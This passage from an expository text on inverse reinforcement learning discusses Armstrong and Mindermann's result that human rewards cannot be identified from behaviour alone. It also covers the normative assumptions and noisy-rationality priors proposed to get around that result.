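Moreover, for any sensible explanation, reversing both the reward and the planner gives another of about the same complexity. For example, the commuter who usually takes the faster road might want to waste time but usually choose the wrong road for doing so. In the entropy model, changing the signs of both r and λ leaves the policy unchanged, so only the usual requirement that λ be positive rules out the reversed reward. That requirement is an assumption about people that no log of their behavior could confirm.

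Armstrong and Mindermann's results hold only for programming languages in which a few basic operations are short, because program length depends on the language. They also conjecture that the explanations people would consider reasonable are more complex than the absurd ones, and support this with qualitative evidence, such as disagreement between cultures about what counts as rational.

Observing more environments doesn't overcome the impossibility result, because an unrestricted planner can behave differently in each one. Calibrating the planner on known rewards, as Ghosal and colleagues did, overcomes it only if we assume that the person plans the same way for the unknown reward. The tests and estimators above also avoid the result only by making assumptions about how people behave, such as that two people share a habit or that there is a limit on how much a demonstrator loses.

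Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people routinely judge what others want and where they make mistakes, and that these judgments often agree. People must therefore share assumptions about preferences and rationality that go beyond simplicity, and an algorithm could use them too. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and suggest looking for the smallest set that would let an algorithm infer the rest from data.

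They also describe an early reply that takes this approach. It represents the planner by a flexible model with many parameters, starts the model at noisy rationality, and then adjusts it to fit the behavior of a systematically irrational agent. This starting point favors planners that roughly pursue the reward over planners that ignore or oppose it, while still allowing biases that no temperature could describe. Armstrong and Mindermann call the method a promising first try. It assumes only that people are close to noisily rational, which is weaker than assuming they are noisily rational, so it is likely to struggle most with people whose behavior is far from noisy rationality.
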